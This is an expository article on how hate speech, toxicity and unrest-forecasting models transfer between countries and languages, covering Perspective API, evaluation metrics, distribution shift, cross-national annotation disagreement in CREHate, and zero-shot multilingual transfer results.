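# How well predictors of unrest, hate speech and toxicity transfer between countries

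## What these predictors do and what changes when they move

Companies and researchers use statistical models to find hate speech and abuse in online posts, to pick reports of protest out of the news, and to estimate where unrest will break out next. Developers usually build such a model on data from a few countries, very often on English text, and other people run it somewhere else. A model's source context is the country, language and period its training data come from, and its target context is the country, language and period in which somebody uses it. Transfer means using a model in a target context that differs from its source context. How much accuracy the model loses in transfer depends on what differs between the two contexts, and nobody can detect that loss from a score measured in the source context.

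### Classifiers, detectors and forecasters

A hate or toxicity classifier gives a piece of text a score, normally between 0 and 1. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) includes a sample of comments removed by forum moderators. One began "How stupid are these politicians!!" and went on to demand that opportunities be based on merit alone. Perspective API, the best-known toxicity classifier, gave it 0.83. A score that high is reasonable for detecting offensive language, because the comment insults people, but not for detecting hate speech, which attacks people for a group characteristic such as religion or ethnicity.

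Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 as a service that scores comments for toxicity, and has always offered it free. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Perspective also scores narrower attributes, such as insult, threat and identity attack, and covers 18 languages. Jigsaw (2021) reported that it handled 500 million requests a day in February 2021, and Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, an undated page, puts the figure at almost two billion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself, and most of the others used it to score online debate, the training data of language models or their output.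 The service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no direct help with migration.

An event detector takes a news article and decides whether it reports an event of a given kind. *Overview of CLEF 2019 Lab ProtestNews* (Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues, 2019) describes the ProtestNews task, which was set for competing teams. The input was a local news article in English, and the correct output was 1 if the article reported at least one protest that had happened or was happening, and 0 otherwise. Political scientists want such detectors because decades of newspapers from many countries are too much for people to read.

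A forecaster uses information available today to estimate the chance of an event, or the number of events, in a named place and a future period. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026), in *From Seasonality to Semantics*, built one for Bolivia, where protesters often block the main roads. It uses the record of past roadblocks and the day's news headlines to estimate the probability of a roadblock somewhere on six strategic routes for each of the next seven days. Redl and Hlatshwayo (2021), in *Forecasting Social Unrest*, estimated the risk of unrest in the following year for 125 countries. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, describes in its *CAST methodology* a system that predicts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each province over six successive four-week periods. The system does not predict protests.

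Event detection and event forecasting often both start from the news, but only forecasting has a lead time. Deng and Ning (2021) formalize this difference in *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning*. A forecaster maps a location's features up to time t to an event label at time t + Δ, where the lead time Δ is at least one step. A detector labels what an article already reports, so a human reader can check its answer the same day. If a union announces a road blockade for Thursday, a ProtestNews detector should return 0 for that article, because nothing has happened yet. The same headline counts as evidence for the Bolivian forecaster, in which Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti give an announced march or roadblock a weight of 0.60, compared with 1.0 for a confirmed roadblock and 0.20 for a strike or union demand.

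Forecasting can also depend on detection. Forecasters learn from databases of past events, and software codes some of those databases from the news. If that software misses protests in one country, the country will look calm to every forecaster that uses the data. The Bolivian system also contains a text classifier, a ready-made multilingual model that assigns the headline weights without any training on labelled Bolivian headlines. Even a forecaster used only in the country it was built for can therefore involve transfer.

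What a mistake costs depends on who acts on the output. The New York Times uses Perspective to decide which comments its moderators read first, so a false alarm there costs a moderator a minute. The gaming platform FACEIT uses the score to warn or ban players, and there a false alarm costs someone their access until a human hears the appeal. A miss leaves the abuse in front of its target. When developers filter the training text of a language model, a false alarm silently deletes the text. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs, so filtering removes those disproportionately. (Guard models, the classifiers that screen a language model's prompts and answers, make the same two kinds of error.)

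Forecasts go to investors, suppliers and, according to ACLED's *Early warning*, analysts who follow unrest in a single region of a country. A haulier who believes a false alarm holds back lorries unnecessarily, and one who gets no warning of a roadblock may have lorries stranded. For Bolivia, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti cite estimates that a month of continuous roadblocks costs 4% of GDP. They also cite reports that food prices tripled and that patients died because nobody could move them.

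### From definition to action

Builders of all these systems follow much the same steps: they define what they are looking for, sample cases, label them, train a model, and choose a threshold and the action it triggers. The source context affects every step. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz, in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, documented the early steps unusually well for their dataset of 100,000 English and 100,000 Turkish tweets, nearly all from 2020 and 2021.

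Their definition calls a tweet hateful if it targets, threatens or incites violence against people because of some identifying trait. They looked for hate in tweets about religion, gender, race, politics and sports. Of the 20,000 Turkish sports tweets, 6,373 are labeled hateful. Many of those would probably not count as hate speech under a law that protects only characteristics like ethnicity and religion. Definitions of events are no easier to transfer between countries. *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* (2023) warns that "protest" may or may not mean the same as "demonstration", depending on the context.

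Toraman and colleagues sampled tweets by searching for keywords, and most of the Turkish keywords were translations of the English ones. Turkish terms of abuse with no English counterpart were therefore less likely to be sampled. The search returned 7,325 hateful tweets in English and 27,593 in Turkish. Neither number measures how common hate is on Twitter, because the keywords selected tweets by topic. The gap may also exist because Twitter policed English more strictly, as Toraman and colleagues suspect. Perspective's sample was skewed differently, with English dominating. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes 38 million training records, which Jigsaw drew from comments submitted by its clients and translated into several languages.

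People then have to label the sample. Twenty students aged 20 to 26 labeled the English and Turkish tweets, with five students assigned to each tweet. All five agreed on only 38% of the tweets. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.395 for English and 0.417 for Turkish, which Toraman and colleagues note is higher than in comparable datasets. The labels a model learns from therefore depend partly on who the annotators are. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and those who had suffered harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Twenty older annotators might have labeled the same tweets differently. Forecasting models learn from event records instead of annotators' labels; in Bolivia, those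 records came from the national road administration.

A model trained to reproduce labels from text alone learns whatever correlates with those labels in the training sample. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* suggests this happened because names of minorities probably appeared mostly as insults in the training comments.

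The threshold turns a score into a decision. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for news sites from Perspective's first year, sets it at 0.8 by default, while researchers have often used 0.7 without reporting it. Sources disagree about what a score of 0.8 means. According to Perspective's documentation, as a user copied it into a GitHub discussion, 8 out of 10 people would perceive such a comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. Relying on Jigsaw's own technical documentation, they say that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, and that the result doesn't match annotator agreement, severity or the prevalence of toxicity in any real forum. If they are right, there is no particular reason to expect a threshold that works on one site to work on another.

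The last step is acting on the prediction. One site that used Coral warned commenters whose text exceeded the threshold and gave them a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still exceeded the threshold, the comment waited for a moderator. This response is mild as long as a moderator who understands the comment is on duty. If none of the moderators could read the language, the same threshold would lead to something close to deletion instead of a short delay.

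### Scoring the predictions

Suppose moderators read 1,000 posts, judge 100 of them hateful, and set their verdicts against a classifier's scores. The figures are invented.

| Classifier's score | Hateful posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 30 | 35 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.5 | 15 | 155 |
| 0 to just under 0.2 | 5 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 125 posts, and 80 of them are hateful. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 80/125 = 0.64. Recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, is 80/100 = 0.80. The false positive rate, the share of non-hateful posts that it flags, is 45/900 = 0.05. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to 0.83 and lowers recall to 0.50. Precision also falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate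 stay the same.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. Many papers report macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class. F1 for the "not hateful" class is 0.96, so macro-F1 is 0.84. This is higher than 0.71 only because harmless posts are easy to recognise.

Two other measures don't require choosing a threshold, because they are calculated from how the classifier ranks the posts. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is calculated by lowering the threshold one band at a time, multiplying the precision at each step by the recall just gained, and adding the results. For the table, that gives 0.50 × 0.83 + 0.30 × 0.64 + 0.15 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.66. A random ranking would score about 0.10, which is the base rate (the share of all posts that are hateful). AUC is the chance that a random hateful post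 scores above a random other post, counting ties as half. Here it is 0.94, and a random ranking would get 0.5. The same classifier on the same posts scores 0.66 on one measure and 0.94 on the other, so two papers that seem to disagree may be reporting different measures.

The Bolivian forecaster reached an AUC of 0.677 when predicting roadblocks one day ahead. Given one day with a roadblock and one without, it assigns the higher probability to the day with the roadblock about 68% of the time, which is better than guessing but far from certain. The AUC is safer to quote than the paper's precision, recall and F1 scores, because Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti calculated those using the threshold that maximised F1 on the test days, which a user couldn't know in advance.

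### What can shift

Write x for an input, such as the text of a post or the indicators for a province, and y for its correct label, 1 or 0. A context is then a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of input and label. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y|x) is the chance that a given input should be labeled positive. In the other factoring, p(y)p(x|y), p(y) is the base rate, and p(x|y) describes what positive and negative cases look like.

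Input shift means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Users in the target country write in a dialect that hardly occurs in the training posts, for example, but an insult is still an insult. Under base-rate shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same: roadblocks occur on about four days in ten in the Bolivian data and might occur on one day in a hundred elsewhere, although the days before them look alike. Meaning shift is a change in the label that the same input deserves. "Fag" is an everyday word for a cigarette in Britain and a slur against gay men in the United States, so one and the same post can be harmless in London and hateful in Chicago. (Machine-learning researchers call the three covariate shift, label shift and concept shift.)

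A new base rate also changes p(y|x). By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of the positive label by the same factor for every input. Suppose a comment has an 80% chance of being toxic, or odds of 4 to 1, in a collection where half the comments are toxic. In a forum where one comment in ten is toxic, the odds fall to 4 × 1/9, and the chance is 31%. The ranking of comments stays the same, and the new base rate is the only new number needed to correct every score. Meaning shift raises the odds for some inputs and lowers them for others, so the ranking becomes wrong and no single number can correct the scores.

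Real moves mix all of these changes, but it often helps to ask which one is causing the errors. In a 2021 result that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. AlgorithmWatch found that a gay man's harmless sentence about his own story scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. The insult is unacceptable in Hindi too, and the German sentence is no ruder than the French one, so the correct label stayed the same in both cases. The model failed on the input, probably because its training data differed so much between languages.

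More source data can fix part of this problem. If a dialect appears in 5 of the training posts, a dataset ten times as large will contain about 50 posts in that dialect, and what the model learns from them about p(y|x) will also hold in the target context. More source data won't help with inputs that the source context almost never produces. Another ten million English comments, for example, would contain hardly any Hindi.

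Extra source data do not correct for meaning shift and can make the errors worse. With more American posts, the model learns more exactly how Americans use a word and applies that usage to British smokers' posts with more confidence. A larger American test set would not expose the error either, because its labels reflect the same usage. A developer can get the missing information only by asking people who know the target context for their judgement.

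## How judgements of hate differ between countries that share a language

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether labels from one country can be used in another that shares its language. For their dataset, CREHate, they had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts. Because the posts were identical, any difference between two countries' labels must come from meaning shift, chance variation from small panels, or both, and not from input shift.

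### The same posts in five countries

Lee and colleagues built CREHate from 980 posts in SBIC, an older collection that leans heavily towards the United States, and 150 posts from each of the other four countries. To find the local posts, they asked people who had spent most of their lives in each country to name the groups that attract abuse and the words abusers use, then searched for those terms on Reddit and in the comments under YouTube news videos. Two locals judged a first batch of comments from each country, and the researchers kept 50 that neither called hateful, 50 that one did and 50 that both did. Two people from the same country had therefore already disagreed on a third of the local posts, so a representative sample would probably show more agreement than CREHate does.

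Five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged every post, and the majority answer became that country's label. In total, 1,061 people took part. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts, one country dissented on 25.5%, and the other 18.3% split three to two. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. For example, the panels in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled an Australian comment containing a slur for Aboriginal people as hateful, but those in Singapore and the United States did not.

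Two panels of five from the same country would also disagree sometimes. To measure how much, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 judgements on each post, ignoring nationality. These groups agreed on about 81% of posts. Agreement between the average pair of countries is only two percentage points lower, and Australia and Britain agree more often than random groups do. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa is seven points lower, a much larger gap than chance would produce. The national differences are therefore real, but most of the 21% average disagreement between countries would occur without them.

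Some of the apparent differences between nationalities may also come from how the annotators were recruited or how old they were. Lee and colleagues used one crowdwork service to recruit Americans, another for Singaporeans and a third for the other three nationalities. Of the South African annotators, 73% were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans.

To find out why countries disagreed, two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and assigned each a likely reason. Ambiguity accounted for 44.3% and subjectivity for 37.5%. Sarcasm was the most common single reason, followed by annotators' own views on divisive topics, swearing, and missing context. Missing context was more common among the local posts, and countries also agreed less on those posts (76.2%, against 80.5% for the SBIC posts). These reasons are informed guesses, since nobody asked the annotators, and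 the two researchers agreed only moderately before they discussed their answers.

Nationality appears to matter even less in a larger experiment. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English comments on a five-point scale. Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Chinese-influenced region of East Asia to 1.19 in the Arab region. But differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, while countries explained 2.9% and regions 0.7%.

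Those percentages show how strict people are on average across all comments. If one country is stricter about everything, a lower threshold there is enough. It is harder to correct for a country that disagrees about *which* comments are worst. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) examined this disagreement in the same ratings. Regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation, which are the ones a hate speech classifier has to get right. They disagreed less about a random set of comments, even though the researchers had deliberately filled it with ambiguous ones.

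### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Measured disagreement also depends on what researchers ask annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. Descriptive labels can be used to survey beliefs, while prescriptive labels suit a platform that wants a model to enforce its policy.

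They showed the difference with 200 tweets and three groups of 20 annotators:

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same definition question with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A short definition made no difference. People who read one apparently kept using their own judgement, and only detailed instructions changed that.

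CREHate is much closer to the first two rows than to the third. Its annotators read a short definition based on the United Nations' and a few examples, and were then asked to label posts from their own cultural perspective and to think about how their compatriots would see them. The 56.2% therefore mostly measures opinion. Trained moderators in the same five countries would probably agree more often if they all applied one long policy. It is hard to say how much more, because Röttger and colleagues didn't compare countries. Davani and colleagues did compare regions, and gave half of their raters a one-sentence definition. The regional differences were smaller with the definition but still significant, which is about what one would expect from such a short one.

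Even with detailed rules, people can judge the same comment differently. *Hate Speech Criteria*, a 2022 paper on how to define hate speech for a given task, notes that even experts applying criminal law may reach different verdicts. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, used the same labeling scheme in all three countries. Annotators consistently agreed less on whether a comment about gender was negative, positive or neutral than on whether it was about gender. Annotators who follow the guidelines perfectly can also agree and still be wrong, for example if none of them knows that a word is a slur in Nigeria.

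### The ceiling on a single model

Suppose countries A and B each label the same ten posts and disagree about two of them. A model that sees only the text gives one answer per post, so on each disputed post it is right in one country and wrong in the other. Even if it gets the other eight right, these are its best possible scores:

| Answers on the two disputed posts | Correct in A | Correct in B |
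|---|---|---|
| Both follow A | 10 | 8 |
| One follows each country | 9 | 9 |
| Both follow B | 8 | 10 |

If two countries agree on a share *a* of posts, a single model's average accuracy over the two can't exceed (1 + *a*)/2, however much data it trains on. With 80% agreement, for example, no model can exceed 90% accuracy in both countries. Singapore and South Africa agree on 74% of posts, so the limit for their average is (1 + 0.74)/2, or 87%.

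The same calculation works for all five countries. A single model does best by giving every post the label that most of the countries chose. That label matches all five countries on 56.2% of posts, four on 25.5% and three on 18.3%, so the model's average accuracy is 0.562 + 0.8 × 0.255 + 0.6 × 0.183, or about 88%. Larger panels would raise this maximum somewhat, because part of the 12-point shortfall comes from the small size of the current ones.

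Lee and colleagues tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and its accuracy averaged 78.2%, well below the limit set by disagreement between countries. At least nine percentage points of its errors therefore had other causes. It was most accurate against the American labels (80.6%) and least accurate against the Singaporean ones (74.7%). The gap persisted on posts where a country's own five annotators were unanimous, so noisy labels in Singapore can't be the whole explanation.

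### Telling the model which country it is in

A model can exceed the ceiling if it gives different answers for different countries. The easiest way to attempt this is to name the country in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues did this, GPT-4 changed only 6.5% to 8% of its answers. Naming Singapore slightly lowered GPT-4's accuracy on Singapore's labels, to 73.3%.

They also trained seven smaller language models of the BERT family in four ways. The simplest was to train a separate model on each country's labels. In multi-label training, one model outputs five answers for each post, one per country. Multi-task training shares most of the network but gives each country its own final layer. In the fourth method, they put a country tag in front of the post and trained on each combination of post and country as a separate example. The table gives macro-F1 on each country's labels, averaged here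 over the seven models.

| Training | Australia | Britain | Singapore | South Africa | United States | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country's labels | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Multi-label | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Multi-task | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Country tag | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

All three joint methods beat training on one country alone, by three or four points on average. The differences among the three are too small to mean much because the test set has only about 237 posts. Country tags are more practical because they don't require every country to label every post.

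The joint models may have learned how the countries differ, or they may only have benefited from five times as many labels. Each label is based on five judgements, so a single country's labels are noisy, and the other countries' labels help to average out the noise. A model trained on one pooled label per post would have separated the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. Labels from other countries helped when added to local labels, but the scores don't show that they can replace local labels.

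In *Seeing Hate Differently*, Cai and Zafarani (2025) used CREHate to predict how an individual annotator would label a post, based on the annotator's country, religion, gender and other attributes. Their method represents each person by combinations of attributes, such as "American Christian man". It reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for an ordinary BERT model with background tags and 71.1% for GPT-5 without any training on the dataset. Removing the representation of the annotator's background lowered accuracy by about one point, so the gain is small for the amount of personal data required. Cai and Zafarani also doubt that the model captures culture. They gave it an insulting phrase about women and the same phrase about men, expecting each gender to be more sensitive to insults against itself, but the model predicted higher scores from women in both cases.

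More capable general models haven't solved the problem. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labeled its comments for sexism. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller Arabic models trained on the dataset had fairly similar macro-F1 scores but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. The trained models missed implicit sexism, such as prescriptions about how women should behave. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition reduced the over-flagging but didn't eliminate it. Because only speakers of a comment's own dialect labeled it, the dataset can't yet be used to test whether Saudis and Moroccans would disagree about the same comment.

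A test of country-specific judgement needs labels tied to specific countries. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) uses such labels for stereotypes. The model must judge whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China recognise a statement as a stereotype, and the correct answer can differ by country.

### Words and countries missing from the training data

Countries that share a language can still differ in vocabulary. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, looked for words that Perspective scored incorrectly in 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. First they found words that were unusually common in the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic in one country. Then they substituted each word for "person" in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going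 to the movies with a person", and recorded how the score changed. Finally, 25 people in each country rated a sample of the words.

This exposed two kinds of error. First, some harmless words raised Perspective's score. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" 0.17, and words like "muslim" and "hindu" had a similar effect. Second, some insults barely raised it. A sentence with "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists, scored 0.18, but the same sentence with "prostitutes in the press" scored 0.71. (The Hindi insult in the previous section, which scored 0.10, comes from the same experiment.) The local raters mostly confirmed these findings, but those in Nigeria found several of the supposedly harmless words, including "feminist", more offensive than the researchers had expected.

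As with the Hindi insult, both kinds of error can occur without disagreement about values. Either the model lacked the word, or a group's name mostly appeared next to abuse in its training data. A country-specific word list would help with the first kind. To correct the second, Ghosh and colleagues trained a similar model on public Jigsaw data and tried three repairs: deleting training comments that contained the affected words, masking the words, and further training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples for each word. None reduced the bias much, and deleting comments also lowered F1 from 0.70 to 0.60. These results concern Perspective as it was in 2021, before the new version that Lees and colleagues described.

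*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) reverses CREHate's design by comparing three languages within one country, Singapore. The targets of hate differed most between the languages, the kinds of threat attributed to those targets differed less, and the moral terms used differed least. Language models labeled the data, and two of them produced the same ordering but disagreed about how much hate there was. The similarity in moral terms could still partly result from language models labeling in similar ways.

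If targets and slurs are local, it matters which countries the training data come from. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. For English, Arabic and Spanish, they used location data to find where the people who posted the tweets lived, and compared this with where speakers of each language live.

| Language | Countries that supply most of the located tweets | Examples of under-represented countries |
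|---|---|---|
| English | United States, Britain | India, Nigeria, Pakistan |
| Arabic | Jordan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq |
| Spanish | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

The Arabic and Spanish imbalances are largely deliberate. Jordan dominates the Arabic data because one very large dataset was explicitly designed to study it. English datasets mostly follow the make-up of Twitter's users, and their creators almost never mention a country. None of the English datasets reports where both its posts and its annotators come from. In one widely used set of 80,000 English tweets, 48% of the annotators were Venezuelan. The survey could identify the country of only 8% of the English posts, so the exact shares are uncertain. Whatever the shares are, the missing documentation prevents a developer in Lagos, for example, from checking whose judgements an English dataset contains.

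### One standard or many

With better data, a platform would know how Singaporeans and South Africans judge a post, but not which of them to follow. One answer is to apply the same standard everywhere, and another is to apply each country's own standard within that country.

The obvious argument for one standard is consistency, since a post is visible in many countries at once. People can object to a written rule only if they know what it is, and Röttger and colleagues count making the rule visible among the main benefits of prescriptive annotation. Davani and colleagues, who measured the regional differences, warn against turning them straight into policy, because a group that finds fewer comments offensive doesn't necessarily need a laxer rule.

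The more serious argument is about minorities, because a "local standard" set by majority vote can easily be the standard of the people who insult them. A comment from Singapore in CREHate called the attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". The Australian and British panels labeled it hateful, but the Singaporean panel did not. Only 5% of the Singaporean annotators were Muslim, whereas nearly all Malays in Singapore are, so the five people who judged the comment most likely included no Malay. They may have understood the remark better than the Australians did, or they may just have been used to it. In the Arabic sexism dataset, each panel consisted of two men and one woman, so the men could outvote the woman on every comment.

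Advocates of local standards can reply that a global standard also reflects particular countries' norms. Tonneau and colleagues expect models built on data from over-represented countries to impose those countries' norms elsewhere, leading to excessive moderation. Their example is "Paki", a racial slur in Britain and a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan. Applying a British ban on the word in Pakistan would remove Pakistanis' posts about themselves. Laws differ too, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes how a dataset's creators could base their annotation rules on a region's hate speech law and political situation. Global rules don't automatically protect minorities either. Röttger and colleagues note that whoever chooses the one belief that the guidelines encode may ignore marginalised people who had no part in writing them.

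Local standards also depend on which local people do the rating. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that their Indian raters over-represented the middle class, upper castes and a few states with technology hubs. Members of a minority may also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) is about how attitudes to reclaimed slurs vary within the communities that the slurs target.

Much of this dispute goes away once one separates what a post means from what a platform should allow. Both sides should want Pakistanis to explain how Pakistanis use a word, and Singaporeans to say whether a Singaporean is being sarcastic. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) separates the two questions in this way. Its 36 annotators, three for each combination of language and country, all applied the platform's own policy, but they knew the language and the local setting well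 enough to understand the posts. That seems the best default for a platform with a single policy, and it would resolve much of the ambiguity that Lee and colleagues found.

People who understand a post can still disagree about whether it is wrong, as with religious advice on how women should dress. Someone then has to decide whose judgement counts before measuring accuracy, because the labels in the test set depend on that decision.

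## Training on one language and detecting hate in another

A developer who wants to detect hate speech in Malay or Persian may find very few labelled posts. The usual solution is to train the detector on labelled posts from a language that has more of them. The results range from about as good as training on local data to worse than random guessing.

### How labels in one language can serve another

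Transfer between languages relies on a multilingual encoder, a neural network that turns a text in any of about 100 languages into a list of numbers called a representation. Google's mBERT, an early example, was trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles in 104 languages. Its training data did not match Italian words to their English translations. But words with the same meaning tend to occur in similar contexts in every language, so texts with similar meanings tend to get similar representations.

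To make a classifier, a developer adds a final layer and fine-tunes the network on labelled posts in the source language, say English. If h(x) is the representation of post x, the classifier's score is

score(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights w, the constant b and the encoder itself until the scores match the English labels. The developer then feeds Italian posts into the same network without changing anything. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer, because the classifier has had no labelled examples in the target language.

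A classifier trained on English posts scores an Italian post correctly if the post's representation is close to those of English training posts that deserve the same label. An unfamiliar slang word can leave the Italian post far from all the English ones, and an idiom can place it near English posts that deserve a different label.

Two other methods need no labels in the target language. The developer can translate each post into English and give the translation to an English classifier, or ask a general language model whether the post is hateful.

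### Italian swearing mistaken for misogyny

*Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021) was the first clear demonstration that zero-shot transfer can fail. Nozza fine-tuned mBERT on English, Italian and Spanish posts, separately for hate against immigrants and hate against women. The table shows macro-F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training language | Immigrants, Italian posts | Immigrants, Spanish posts | Women, Italian posts | Women, Spanish posts |
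|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test posts | 78 | 63 | 81 | 84 |
| English | 59 | 63 | 45 | 55 |
| Spanish for Italian, Italian for Spanish | 68 | 67 | 34 | 46 |

For detecting hate against women, Spanish and Italian were worse sources of training data for each other than English was, although they are much more closely related to each other than to English. The main cause was swearing. A common Italian exclamation contains words that literally mean "pig" and "slut", but Italians use it roughly as English speakers use "bloody hell". One tweet used it to ask how anyone could break the washing machine. Such exclamations occurred in 294 of the 1,000 Italian test tweets. The transferred model classified 9 of these correctly, compared with 291 for the model trained on Italian.

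This is input shift at the level of words, since the exclamation never occurs in English or Spanish posts, but it behaves like meaning shift inside the network. The encoder puts the exclamation, which is harmless in the target language, near literal insults to women, which are often hateful in the source data.

When Nozza removed the exclamations from the data, the score for English to Italian rose from 45 to 66, which closed a large part of the gap but not all of it. The original gap was probably larger than it would be on ordinary tweets, because the researchers who collected the data searched for keywords, and 78% of the Spanish test tweets about women contained a word of this kind.

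*Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (Montariol, Riabi and Seddah, 2022) repeated the comparison with datasets of 2,591 posts each and five training runs per model. This time, transfer also failed in some cases for hate against immigrants. On Spanish posts, for example, mBERT scored 48.5 after training on English and 80.9 after training on Spanish. Nozza's good result for transfer from English to Spanish had therefore depended partly on a weak Spanish baseline.

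A better encoder improves transfer. XLM-T, which was pretrained on 200 million tweets in more than 30 languages, raised the English-to-Italian score for misogyny from 43 to 61, but it reached 90 when trained on Italian labels. Montariol and colleagues also trained a similar encoder on two other tasks, sentiment analysis and recognising names, in all three languages at once. This improved transfer by 2.5 points on average for hate against immigrants and worsened it by 4.7 points for hate against women.

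### Fourteen languages and 196 combinations

Results from three European languages can't show which pairs of languages work in general. The best evidence on that is *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, October 2026). The paper fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta, separately on each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. Eight of the languages had about 9,000 training posts each, half of them hateful. The other six had fewer, down to 2,060 for Persian. Each score is the average macro-F1 of five runs.

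Models trained and tested on the same language scored between 75 (Korean and Chinese) and 96 (English). Transfer scores varied much more:

| Source and target | Transfer score | Score with target-language training |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu to Hindi | 85 | 85 |
| Arabic to Persian | 80 | 80 |
| Urdu to Bengali | 79 | 79 |
| Indonesian to Malay | 78 | 78 |
| English to French | 78 | 94 |
| Bengali to Urdu | 70 | 85 |
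| English to German | 69 | 90 |
| Malay to Indonesian | 63 | 82 |
| Turkish to Arabic | 58 | 91 |
| Chinese to Arabic | 38 | 91 |

About half of the posts in most of the test sets are hateful, except in Urdu (30%) and Spanish (62.5%). On a set that is half hateful, random guessing scores about 50, and giving every post the same label scores 33. The model trained on Chinese therefore did worse on Arabic than random guessing would. Ordinary feeds contain far less hate, so even the good scores don't show how many false alarms a moderator would see.

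Bokaei and colleagues write that some transferred models beat local training, naming Arabic and Indonesian as sources for Persian and Urdu as a source for Hindi and Bengali. Their matrix doesn't support this. On Persian, training on Arabic scores 80, the same as training on Persian itself, and training on Indonesian scores 79. Training on Urdu ties with local training on both Hindi and Bengali. The claim fits better with Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google that they also tested, where training on Urdu scored 82 on Hindi and training on Hindi itself scored 75. With the newer Gemma-4-4B, that pair tied again, and only Urdu to Bengali beat local training, by two points.

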